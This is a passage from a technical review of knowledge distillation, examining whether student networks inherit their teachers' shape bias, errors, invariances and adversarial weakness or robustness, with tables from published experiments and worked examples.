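Suppose a network assigns 15 of 100 such images to the shape's class, 45 to the texture's class, and the other 40 to different classes. Its shape bias is 15/(15 + 45), or 0.25. The score excludes those 40 images, so it measures the network's preference between shape and texture, not how well it recognises either.

### A teacher that learned from stylised images

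Ojha and colleagues used a ResNet50 teacher trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each picture keeps its label but is redrawn in the style of an arbitrary painting. This makes texture a poor guide to the class, and the teacher had a shape bias of about 0.81. A ResNet18 student trained alone had a shape bias of 0.21. They distilled the teacher into the student using only ordinary photographs, once with a lower and once with a higher weight on the loss term for matching the teacher.

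| Student | Shape bias, lighter | Accuracy, lighter | Shape bias, heavier | Accuracy, heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.26 | 70.7% | 0.50 | 61.5% |
| Features (Hint) | 0.22 | 70.5% | 0.24 | 68.8% |
| Contrastive (CRD) | 0.24 | 70.0% | 0.25 | 69.6% |

Soft labels and contrastive matching both raised the shape bias, but only heavily weighted soft labels had a large effect, closing about half of the gap to the teacher. The student trained with that heavier weight scored almost nine points below the independent student's 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs, close to the teacher's 60.2%. The table isn't a fair ranking of the methods, since the heavier weight was nine times the lighter one for soft labels but only one and a half times for contrastive matching.

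The student may have acquired the preference for shape through the teacher's varying confidence, which also seems to be how students acquire similar saliency maps. For example, if a curled-up cat has an outline like a cushion's, a teacher that relies on shape will probably give "cushion" a higher probability than one that relies on texture. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The experiment also had no control teacher, so heavily weighted soft labels might raise shape bias whatever the teacher's own bias. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, ran a similar experiment with several controls. They trained their teacher on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it captures contours more reliably than textures. During distillation, the teacher received the recording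 and the student received the original photograph. Both were ResNet-34s, as were the control teachers, which had been trained on other versions of ImageNet.

| Teacher's training images | Student's shape bias | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (independent) | 0.212 | 73.9% |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.214 | 74.7% |
| Greyscale photographs | 0.251 | 74.6% |
| Edge drawings | 0.270 | 71.1% |
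| Pure black and white | 0.284 | 64.8% |
| Event recordings | 0.375 | 69.7% |
| Event recordings, soft labels only | 0.487 | 53.5% |

Distilling from the teacher trained on ordinary photographs barely changed the student's shape bias, so distillation alone doesn't produce the effect. Low accuracy doesn't explain it either. The student of the black-and-white teacher was less accurate than the student trained on true labels and the event teacher's soft labels, yet its shape bias was lower. The rise to 0.487 in the last row is harder to interpret, because that student trained without the true labels and also without the random crops and other alterations used for the other students.

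The event teacher was right on only 48.4% of recordings, so its soft labels may have been vaguer than those of the controls. Kihara and colleagues reply that vague labels aren't known to produce a preference for shape, and that the student trained only on the event teacher's soft labels had the strongest preference. They couldn't compare the students' shape bias with the teacher's, because no test of shape bias exists for event data. They examined the students partly to find out what the teacher had learned.

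A network with a higher shape bias isn't necessarily better at using shape. Among Kihara and colleagues' networks, one trained on images altered to fool it had the highest shape bias, 0.572, but recognised only 4.4% of edge drawings, compared with 10.8% for the independent student and 13.3% for the event teacher's student. The researchers also cut photographs into tiles and shuffled them, which preserves texture within each tile but destroys the overall outline. This hurt the event-distilled students more than the independent one. A network trained directly on stylised images had a shape bias of 0.428, but shuffling hurt it only about as much as the independent student. Two networks can therefore have similar shape biases but depend on shape in different ways.

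### Measuring shared mistakes

A student might also inherit its teacher's errors on particular images. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, since accurate models agree on most images anyway. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which asks whether two models get the same images wrong more often than chance would predict. They measure it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's answers:

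κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. For models with accuracies p and q, c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose both models are 80% accurate. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is 68%. If the observed agreement, c_obs, is 80%, then κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. On 100 images, each model makes 20 errors, and they share 10 of them, compared with 4 expected by chance. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same images.

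Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer each model gives, so if one model calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, they still count as consistent. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for two models to share a strategy.

Convolutional networks make similar errors even without distillation. On line drawings, Geirhos and colleagues found a kappa of 0.793 between two separately trained networks with quite different architectures, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-18. On cue-conflict images, a ResNet-50 and a recurrent network reached 0.711, while pairs of people averaged 0.331. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also reports high kappa between vision models. Kappa, like agreement, therefore needs a baseline from an independently trained student.

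Differences in accuracy complicate even that comparison. If the teacher is 90% accurate and the student 70%, kappa cannot exceed 0.41, even if the student repeats all of the teacher's errors. If the student's accuracy rises to 80%, the maximum is 0.62. Distillation usually makes students more accurate, so it could increase kappa without making them imitate the teacher's errors more closely. High accuracy can also lower kappa. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a model's error consistency with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. One proposed remedy, described in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), is to rescale kappa between its theoretical limits.

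### Do students copy their teachers' errors?

The main distillation studies report how often teacher and student choose the same class, rather than kappa. When Mason-Williams and colleagues distilled a ResNet50 into a ResNet18 on ImageNet, with 90% of the weight on the loss term for matching the teacher, disagreement with the teacher fell from 26.4% to 23.5%. When they instead used equal probabilities for every class as a control, disagreement never fell below 25.9%. Distilling from the real teacher increased agreement more on images the teacher got wrong than on those it got right.

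The increase in agreement on the teacher's errors, like the increase in overall agreement, depended heavily on the teacher. For the teacher that fitted its training labels almost perfectly, distillation increased agreement on errors by only about 0.2 percentage points over the best control. For the teacher trained on randomly altered images, the increase was about 12 points. In a small language model that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays, agreement rose by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues call this larger increase on errors negative asymmetric transfer and regard it as a safety concern.

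Distillation can be expected to raise agreement more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers. An independent student is often right where the teacher is right, so agreement there can't rise much, but two models that are both wrong can be wrong in many different ways. The results therefore show that students copy errors, even though the true labels in the same loss penalize them, but not that distillation transmits errors more readily than correct answers. In a more direct test, Mason-Williams and colleagues modified a language-model teacher to make one specific error, and its students copied that error too.

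A student can also come to share a teacher's weakness on a whole group of inputs. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify gender from photographs of faces, but left one of seven racial groups out of its training data. The teacher was more accurate overall than a student trained without distillation, but relatively inaccurate on the omitted group. That student, trained on a different mix of faces, was roughly equally accurate on all groups. Adding distillation on the student's own data raised its overall accuracy but helped less on the omitted group, so the student became less fair. The student may not have copied individual errors, since the teacher's outputs may simply have been less informative about those faces.

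### Between transformers and convolutional networks

The shape experiments described so far used only convolutional networks. Ojha and colleagues also distilled a vision transformer with a shape bias of 0.615 into ResNet18 students. These students had shape biases between 0.20 and 0.22, compared with 0.21 for the independent student. Ojha and colleagues concluded that the two architectures probably differed too much for current distillation methods to overcome.

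The shape-bias result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the soft labels had a weight of only 0.2, against 1.0 for the true labels. That is close to the lighter setting in the stylised experiment, which closed only about 8% of the gap between student and teacher. Closing the same fraction of the gap here would have given a shape bias of about 0.24, not far from the measured value. The experiments did not test the transformer with the heavier weight that had worked for the stylised teacher.

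Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, distilled in the opposite direction, from a convolutional network, RegNetY-16GF, to DeiT, a vision transformer of about the same size. A vision transformer normally computes its answer from an extra token called the class token. They added a second one, the distillation token, and trained its output to match the teacher's top choice, while the class token's output was trained to match the true label. The final answer combines the two outputs. The table shows how often each version was wrong and how often its choice differed from two other models'.

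| | Wrong | Differs from convolutional teacher | Differs from undistilled transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled transformer | 18.2% | 13.3% | – |
| Student, class token | 17.0% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| Student, distillation token | 16.9% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Student, both tokens | 16.6% | 10.2% | 10.7% |

Distillation brought the student's predictions closer to the teacher's, and better accuracy can't be the whole reason. The token trained on the teacher's choices agreed with the teacher more often than the other token did, even though the two were almost equally accurate.

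The figures also show that the student moved towards the teacher's mistakes. Let y be the share of images on which only the student is right, and z the share on which both are wrong but give different answers. Then 2y + z equals their disagreement plus the teacher's error rate (17.1%) minus the student's. This comes to 12.2% for the undistilled transformer and 10.7% for the distilled one, so y or z must have fallen. The distilled student therefore failed on more of the images that the teacher got wrong, or gave the same wrong answer more often. The comparison lacks a student of a different convolutional teacher, the kind of control that Stanton and colleagues used, which would show whether DeiT had learned this teacher's tendencies or those of convolutional networks in general.

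The type of teacher also affected the student's accuracy. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a convolutional teacher with 81.7% produced one with 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherited the convolutional network's inductive bias, the assumptions built into its architecture, and cite Abnar and colleagues for the idea. But the transformer teacher had the same architecture and training data as its student, so the student may have had less to learn from it.

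Mismatched architectures don't fully explain the problem, because distilling a convolutional network into a transformer isn't similarly difficult. The student's flexibility may be a better explanation. A convolutional layer has to apply the same small filter everywhere in an image. A transformer can learn to behave similarly, but a convolutional network has no equally direct way to relate distant parts of an image. Touvron and colleagues describe distillation as a soft way to give a student biases that are hard constraints in its teacher. An experiment by Abnar and colleagues on handwritten digits fits this account. When they distilled a convolutional network into a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in assumptions about how images are arranged, the perceptron's path through training became more like a convolutional network's.

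The two directions have not been tested equally, however. The ResNet18 was several times smaller than its transformer teacher, whose outputs had little weight in the loss, whereas DeiT was as large as its teacher, whose choices had half the weight. Ordinary soft labels had a weight of only 0.1 in DeiT's training, which may explain why they gave no improvement (81.8% accuracy, the same as without a teacher) while the teacher's top choices raised accuracy to 83.0%. DeiT's agreement with its teacher was also measured on ordinary photographs, while shape bias is measured on images unlike any in the transfer set. A fairer comparison would distil the transformer into a larger convolutional network with heavily weighted soft labels, and measure DeiT's shape bias before and after distillation.

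## Do students inherit their teachers' invariances?

A network that prefers shape has partly learned to ignore texture. More generally, a model is invariant to a change g, such as a new colour or a shift to the left, if the change leaves its output the same: f(g(x)) = f(x). It is equivariant if the output changes in step with the input: f(g(x)) = g(f(x)). In an example from *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), moving an object across a photograph should not affect the class that a network predicts, but it should move the predicted box around the object by the same amount. The teacher in *Distilling an atomistic foundation model is all you need* (2026) has both properties. It predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. If the whole group rotates, the predicted energy stays the same and the predicted forces rotate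 with the atoms.

A network can learn an invariance from data, for example by training on recoloured copies of a photograph with the same label, or it can have one built in. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so shifting the image shifts the feature maps (equivariance). Pooling over all positions then discards the location (invariance). Built-in symmetries tend to be far more exact. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scores models of atomic forces on how precisely they preserve rotational symmetry. Families with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98, and most scored 1.000, while three families that learned it from data scored close to zero.

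A distilled student may have neither the changed copies nor the architecture, only the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs.

### Colour

In Ojha and colleagues' colour experiment, the teacher learned its invariance from data. It gave an image and its recoloured copy the same class 92.5% of the time, while the independent student did so 71.3% of the time. The table shows results for the students of this teacher and of the control teacher, which was trained without recolouring.

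| Student | Colour-trained teacher | Control teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 82.1% | 74.0% |
| Contrastive (CRD) | 79.5% | 71.3% |
| Features (Hint) | 72.2% | 72.4% |

With the control subtracted, contrastive training and soft labels each passed on about 8 points of the effect of the teacher's colour training, while feature matching passed on none. A student trained on soft labels made from random noise got almost half of the distilled student's gain in accuracy but hardly any of its gain in consistency, which is further evidence that better accuracy doesn't cause the gain in consistency.

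Feature matching probably failed because Ojha and colleagues had matched a layer in the middle of the network. They repeated the experiment with seven layers, from an early one to the logits, and consistency rose as the matched layer got deeper. Their explanation is that a student that matches a middle layer can still use those features differently from its teacher in the layers above. This would also explain why feature matching did so well in their experiment with coloured digits, where the network had only two convolutional layers and the student matched the second.

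The effect of soft labels persisted under stronger colour changes. As the changes increased over four strengths, the independent student's consistency fell from 60.8% to 39.6%, while the distilled student stayed about 15 or 16 points ahead. When the teacher was a Swin transformer instead of a convolutional network, the lead shrank to about 2 points. The control teacher's student had also gained 2.7 points on the original test, so this small gain may be unrelated to the transformer's handling of colour.

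### Crops and small shifts

Ojha and colleagues ran a similar test with crops. The teacher trained on random crops covering between 8% and 100% of each image, and the students trained only on the centre. The researchers then took two random crops of each test image and checked whether each model assigned both to the same class. With crops covering 30% of the image, the independent student was consistent 50.3% of the time, the soft-label student 56.3% and the contrastive student 55.1%. With crops covering 60%, the figures were 73.3%, 76.8% and 76.6%. Feature matching again made no difference.

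This is weaker evidence than the colour result, because the soft-label student was also 3.9 points more accurate than the independent one. Higher accuracy can raise consistency by itself, since a model that classifies two crops of an image correctly gives them the same class. At the larger crop size, the soft-label student's lead in consistency was smaller than its lead in accuracy. A control teacher trained without random crops would have helped to separate inherited invariance from the effect of accuracy.

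For small shifts, the teacher's invariance came from its architecture. Ordinary convolutional networks are less invariant to shifts than textbooks suggest, because they shrink their feature maps by skipping positions. Suppose a row of features reads 0, 1, 0, 1 and the network keeps every second value. It gets 0, 0, but after a shift of one position it gets 1, 1. If the network first averages neighbouring values, both versions give 0.5, 0.5. Ojha and colleagues used a ResNet50 with such a blurring step as the teacher and an ordinary ResNet18 as the student. Soft labels and contrastive training made the student more consistent under shifts, even though it had no blurring step. As in the crop test, there was no control teacher, which here would have been a ResNet50 without the blurring.

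### From convolutional networks to perceptrons

Abnar and colleagues used a multilayer perceptron as the student and a teacher with a different architecture. A multilayer perceptron has a separate weight for every pixel, so what it learns about a stroke in one place doesn't apply elsewhere. They trained all models on ordinary handwritten digits and tested them on shifted and rescaled ones. The students learned from soft labels alone, at a temperature of 5. As a control, they also used a perceptron as the teacher.

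| | Ordinary digits | Rescaled digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no teacher | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Perceptron, no teacher | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Perceptron, perceptron teacher | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Perceptron, convolutional teacher | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Convolutional network, perceptron teacher | 99.0% | 95.5% | 97.6% |

The convolutional teacher helped much more than the perceptron teacher on both kinds of altered digit, so its students learned something specific to it. But the perceptron student still failed on about half of the shifted digits. This is probably because the outermost pixels of the training images are almost always black, so training barely changes the weights attached to them, as with the second weight in the earlier linear example. The student has to use these weights when a digit moves towards the edge.

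The last row of the table shows the reverse case, in which perceptrons taught convolutional students. These students lost almost none of their tolerance for shifts, although their teachers had very little. Distillation on ordinary digits moved the more flexible perceptron student some way towards its teacher, but barely moved the more constrained convolutional student.

### Choosing images that expose the invariance

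Nix, Shrinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Can Functional Transfer Methods Capture Simple Inductive Biases?*, found that existing methods did not transfer even shift equivariance, and proved that matching the similarity structure of a teacher's internal representations cannot guarantee that it transfers. *Understanding the Role of the Projector in Knowledge Distillation* (2023), however, measured equivariance in the internal feature maps of students whose teachers had a different architecture, and found that distillation made them preserve spatial positions better.

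Nix, Burg and Sinz (2023), in *HARD*, argued that the fault lies mainly with the transfer set. They added a second network, the augmentor, which alters the training images. It searches for an altered image x̃ that maximises

λₛ · D[student(x̃), teacher(x̃)] − λₜ · D[teacher(x̃), teacher(x)]

where D is a distance between outputs. The first term rewards images on which student and teacher disagree, and the second penalises images on which the teacher's answer changes. The augmentor therefore looks for changes that the teacher ignores and the student doesn't. The student then trains to match the teacher on these images, and the two phases alternate. In the digit experiment, the augmentor could only shift, rotate, rescale or skew an image. The table gives accuracy on shifted digits.

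| | Convolutional teacher, perceptron student | ResNet18 teacher, vision transformer student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| Student without a teacher | 35.2% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary distillation | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| Distillation with generated images | 68.9% | 84.1% |
| No teacher, true labels on shifted images | 86.5% | 93.7% |

Ordinary distillation transferred very little of the teachers' advantage, but distilling the same teachers with generated images transferred most of it. Inspection showed that the augmentor had learned to move the digits around.

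The last row shows that someone who already knows which invariance they want can do without a teacher, by shifting the images and keeping the labels. The augmentor is useful when nobody has listed the teacher's invariances, although here the researchers had narrowed the search to a family of changes that included the right one.

### Verb agreement

The verb-agreement task of Abnar and colleagues is a comparable case in language. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb should stay the same if "cabinet" becomes "cabinets". Nouns like "cabinet" that differ in number from the subject are called attractors, and LSTMs are better than Transformers at ignoring them. Abnar and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's word-by-word reading, its limited memory, and its use of the same operation at every step.

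They tested whether Transformers with some of these features inherited more from an LSTM teacher. The LSTM chose the right verb form 97.7% of the time.

| Student | No teacher | Teacher of its own kind | LSTM teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Transformer that cannot see later words | 96.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| The same, reusing one layer repeatedly | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.5% |

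The LSTM teacher helped all three students, and the two that were already more like an LSTM ended up closest to its score. A teacher with the same architecture as its student had almost no effect.

In a second set-up, Abnar and colleagues trained the models to predict the next word and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb. They averaged accuracy over groups of sentences with different numbers of attractors. A Transformer scored 91.9% without a teacher, 89.6% with a Transformer teacher and 93.0% with an LSTM teacher. With a smaller LSTM teacher, it scored 93.2%, even though its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, rose from 57.5 to 59.1. This student became worse at predicting words in general, so a general improvement can't explain why it handled verbs better.

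### Exact symmetries in physics and chemistry

Some networks have the symmetries of physics built in, which makes them slow and therefore good candidates for distillation. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and a classifier has to identify the particle that started each one. Its answer should be invariant to Lorentz boosts, which are changes in the observer's velocity. In *Efficient and Robust Jet Tagging at the LHC with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Gandrakota and colleagues (2023) distilled LorentzNet, which has this invariance, into a much simpler network that doesn't. The student became more robust to boosts, even when its transfer set contained no boosted jets.

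They concluded that the student had presumably inherited the teacher's inductive bias. But LorentzNet is also a much better classifier than the student, and they had no equally good teacher without the symmetry, so the teacher's accuracy might explain the result instead. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled six teachers, two of them with Lorentz symmetry, into five students, and found that the gains depended mainly on the teacher's accuracy. Even students with built-in Lorentz symmetry learned more from the most accurate teacher, which lacked the symmetry, than from either symmetric teacher. This comparison used ordinary jets, though, so a symmetric teacher could still have a special effect on how students handle boosted ones.

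Molecular modelling has a more direct measure, the equivariance error. Researchers rotate a molecule in many ways, predict the forces each time, and rotate the predictions back. An equivariant model gives the same result every time, and the equivariance error is the variance of these results. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) shows that the loss is approximately the squared error of the average prediction plus the equivariance error. Suppose the true value of a force is 1.1 and the predictions, rotated back, are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Their average is off by 0.1, which contributes 0.01 to the loss. Their variance adds 0.027, so about 73% of the loss is equivariance error.

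In practice the share is far smaller. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) found that it fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps in networks without built-in symmetry. These networks had no equivariant teacher, so a student that trains on molecules in many orientations would have little left to inherit. Detecting inheritance would require distilling an equivariant teacher into an unconstrained student using a single orientation per molecule, then comparing its equivariance error with that of an independent student.

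The student models in *Towards Fast, Specialized Machine Learning Force Fields* (Amin, Raja and Krishnapriyan, 2025) can't provide this test, because rotational symmetry is built into them. But the paper does include a student that is more constrained than its teacher. The teacher, a large model, predicted forces directly, and its energy drifted during a simulation. The student calculated forces as the slope of its predicted energy, which guarantees that energy is conserved. Its energy didn't drift, and it still benefited from the teacher's accuracy. *Distillation of Foundation Models for Time-dependent PDEs* (2026) reports a similar result for shifts. When the experimenters shifted the starting state of a simulation, the teacher's predictions deteriorated after three or four steps, while those of its equivariant student remained consistent.

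A student can also be too small to inherit a symmetry. In *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, Chlon and Chlon (2026) consider a model that must measure the cosine between two directions in space, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, which doesn't change when both directions rotate together. A model that can compute only two products does best by dropping one, say the third. It gives 0 instead of 1 when both directions point along the third axis, but 1 when they rotate together to the first axis. The only fully invariant alternative with two products is to output a constant, which has a higher loss. Chlon and Chlon prove that a student with too few products still breaks the symmetry even when distilled from a perfectly invariant teacher. The limit applies to comparisons between two inputs, such as those in an attention head. Limited width in an ordinary layer doesn't cause it, because a single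 unit can compute an invariant of one input, such as its length.

### How much of the gap closes

These experiments use different scales, but one can compare them by asking how far distillation moved the student from the independent student's score towards the teacher's:

(distilled − independent) / (teacher − independent)

The last column makes the same calculation for the student of the control teacher, still measured against the gap to the main teacher.

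| Property and student | Gap closed | Gap closed with control teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, soft labels | 51% | 13% |
| Colour, contrastive | 39% | 0% |
| Colour, middle-layer features | 4% | 5% |
| Rescaled digits, perceptron | 65% | 27% |
| Shifted digits, perceptron (Abnar and colleagues) | 23% | 4% |
| Shifted digits, perceptron (Nix and colleagues) | 9% | – |
| Shifted digits, vision transformer | 8% | – |
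| Verb agreement, Transformer | 24% | 7% |
| Verb agreement, Transformer that cannot see later words | 62% | below 0 |
| Verb agreement, the same with a reused layer | 73% | below 0 |

A third of the gap on rescaled digits remains, though Abnar and colleagues describe it as almost closed, and a perceptron teacher accounts for a good part of the improvement. With the control subtracted, no image student closed more than about 39% of the gap. The two highest figures for verb agreement are less certain than they look, because the gaps were only about one percentage point.

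On shifted digits, the images in the transfer set mattered more than anything else. With the augmentor's images, the perceptron closed 60% of the gap instead of 9%, and the vision transformer closed 83% instead of 8%.

A student can close half of the gap with its teacher and still be much less reliable. The colour-trained teacher changed its answer on 7.5% of recoloured images, and its soft-label student did so on 17.9%.

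## Do students inherit adversarial weakness or adversarial robustness?

The invariance tests altered images at random. An attacker can instead search for the alteration most likely to change a network's answer. The result, called an adversarial image, looks almost unchanged to a person, but the network misclassifies it. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a network classifies a slightly altered picture of a car as a cat.

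Ojha and colleagues made such images with the iterative gradient-sign method, which starts from the original image and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) )

J is the network's loss for the true label y. The gradient of J has one entry for each pixel value, positive if raising that value would increase the loss and negative if lowering it would. The sign function keeps only each entry's sign, so every value moves by the same small step α. Clipping keeps each value within ε of the original, so the change stays hard to see. Ojha and colleagues used five steps.

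Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a linear classifier has 150,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every input by 0.01 in the worst direction changes its score by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. If a second classifier has the same sign on 60% of its weights, the other 40% push the opposite way, and the same change to the inputs moves its score by 3. If its weights were unrelated to the first classifier's, the effect would be close to zero. A student can therefore share a weakness with its teacher even if the two are only partly similar.

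### Images made to fool the teacher

Ojha and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet test images to attack each teacher and kept the roughly 85% that changed its answer. The table shows how many of these also fooled ResNet18 or VGG11 students.

| Student | ResNet50 to ResNet18 | VGG19 to VGG11 | VGG19 to ResNet18 | Vision transformer to ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44.2% | 62.3% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
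| Soft labels | 52.0% | 69.7% | 43.0% | 21.6% |
| Features (Hint) | 48.3% | 79.8% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Contrastive (CRD) | 50.5% | 70.5% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

With convolutional teachers, every distillation method made the student more vulnerable to the teacher's adversarial images. To test whether distillation had made students easier to fool in general, the experimenters also attacked the VGG11 students with images made for an unrelated ResNet18. These fooled the independent student 69.0% of the time and the distilled ones 70.5% to 70.7%, a much smaller difference than with the teacher's images. The effect doesn't depend on better accuracy, since it also appeared in the distilled students that were no more accurate than the independent one.

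Some effects were larger on CIFAR-100. When a Wide ResNet taught a ShuffleNet, the fooling rate rose from 31.2% to 48.6% with soft labels and to 62.6% with feature matching. In two other pairs, soft labels raised the rate from 42.4% to 51.9% and from 36.6% to 43.3%.

Feature matching had the largest effect in two pairs, which is odd because it had passed on no colour invariance. The effect may be large because the gradient an attacker uses passes back through every layer, including the early ones that feature matching shapes directly.

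The vision transformer passed on almost nothing, as in the shape-bias experiment. The low weight on the soft labels could plausibly explain the shape-bias result, but it is less likely to explain this one, because VGG19 raised the fooling rate of the same kind of student by 7 points with an even lower weight. The difference in architecture probably matters more for this property.

If students share their teachers' weaknesses, an attacker could use a student as a faster substitute for them. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, distilled two teachers into a ResNet-18 and used it to make images that fooled a third network 95% of the time. Images made from both teachers together succeeded 96% of the time but took six times as long to generate. The paper didn't compare the student with a ResNet-18 trained without distillation, so the results don't show how much distillation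 contributed.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed distillation as a defence. They trained a teacher at a high temperature, trained a student of the same architecture on its soft labels at that temperature, and then ran the student at temperature 1. They expected soft labels to keep the student from being overconfident and to make its outputs change more smoothly around each training image. The success rate of their attack fell from 95.9% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.9% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The teacher had no special robustness, so the student was supposed to gain its robustness from distillation itself.

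*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the defence had only disabled the attack. A student at temperature 100 needs logits 100 times as large to produce the same probabilities as another network at temperature 1. Logits of 8, 4 and 0 would become 800, 400 and 0. At temperature 1, the second most likely class then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also becomes zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow, although an adversarial image may be just as close as before. In Carlini and Wagner's networks, the average size of the logits, summed over classes, rose from 5.8 to 482.

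Dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradient solved this problem. With this change and two smaller ones, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of digit images, compared with 86% for an undistilled network. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) succeeded every time on both datasets. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and later studies rely on stronger attacks.

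### Ordinary distillation from a robust teacher

Researchers usually make a network robust by adversarial training. At each training step, they search for the alteration δ to an image, no larger than ε, that most increases the network's loss, and then train the network to classify the altered image correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker alters each one to fool that particular network.

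Robustness is harder to inherit than a weakness, because the model's answer has to hold at every point near an image, and an attacker looks for the worst one. Suppose a linear teacher gives no weight to 149,000 of its 150,000 inputs, and those inputs are always zero in the transfer set. As in the earlier two-weight example, the student keeps its starting weights on the unused inputs. If those weights are 0.01 or −0.01, changing each unused input by 0.01 can move the student's score by up to 14.9, while the teacher's score stays the same.

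Even so, robustness sometimes survives ordinary distillation. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled several teachers into MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. In the ordinary runs shown here, the students learned only from soft labels on unattacked images. The last column gives results for the paper's own method. All figures are accuracies under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

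| Teacher and dataset | Teacher | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, robust distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Robust ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| Robust WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 5.5% | – |
| WideResNet made robust with TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 21.7% | 50.4% |
| Robust WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 1.3% | 27.6% |

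TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on the original and altered images.

The two ResNet18 teachers provide the clearest evidence that students inherit robustness. Neither student trained on adversarial images, yet the student of the robust teacher kept most of that teacher's robustness, while the student of the ordinary control teacher had none.

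The robust WideResNet was just as hard to fool as the robust ResNet18, but its CIFAR-10 student inherited very little of this robustness. The student was 92.5% accurate on ordinary images, compared with its teacher's 84.4%, so it must have learned useful cues that the teacher didn't rely on, and these were evidently easy for an attacker to disrupt. A likely explanation is that the large teacher was almost always right and confident on its training images, so its soft labels were close to the true labels.

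Adding the true labels to the loss had a similar effect. When Goldblum and colleagues gave them 5% of the weight, the ordinary accuracy of the robust ResNet18's student rose from 76.9% to 91.6%, but its robust accuracy fell from 38.2% to 9.7%. Even a weight of 1% reduced robust accuracy to 28.4%. Many distillation experiments give the true labels half the weight or more, so they would be unlikely to show robustness transfer.

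Varying the training images with flips and random crops raised a student's robust accuracy from 32.1% to 38.2%. Showing the student images altered to fool the teacher raised it only to 38.3%, perhaps because the student's weak points differed from the teacher's.

### Matching the teacher under attack

Goldblum and colleagues' method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), searches for the student's weak points directly. Its loss is

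L = α · T² · KL[ teacher(x), student(x + δ) ] + (1 − α) · H[ y, student(x) ]

where δ is the alteration within the permitted range that most increases the student's own loss. The teacher sees the original image, and the student has to give the same soft labels on the altered one. As the student changes during training, so does δ, and the search keeps exposing new weak points.

ARD produced robust students from teachers that had passed on little robustness through ordinary distillation. It also beat adversarial training without a teacher, where MobileNetV2 had a robust accuracy of 46.9% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on CIFAR-100. But most of this robustness doesn't come from the teacher. With an ordinary ResNet18 teacher, which had no robustness to pass on, the ARD student still reached 44.6%. Replacing that teacher with the robust ResNet18 added 5.6 points. This fits the view in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy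 Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) that robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation is an efficient way to transfer it.

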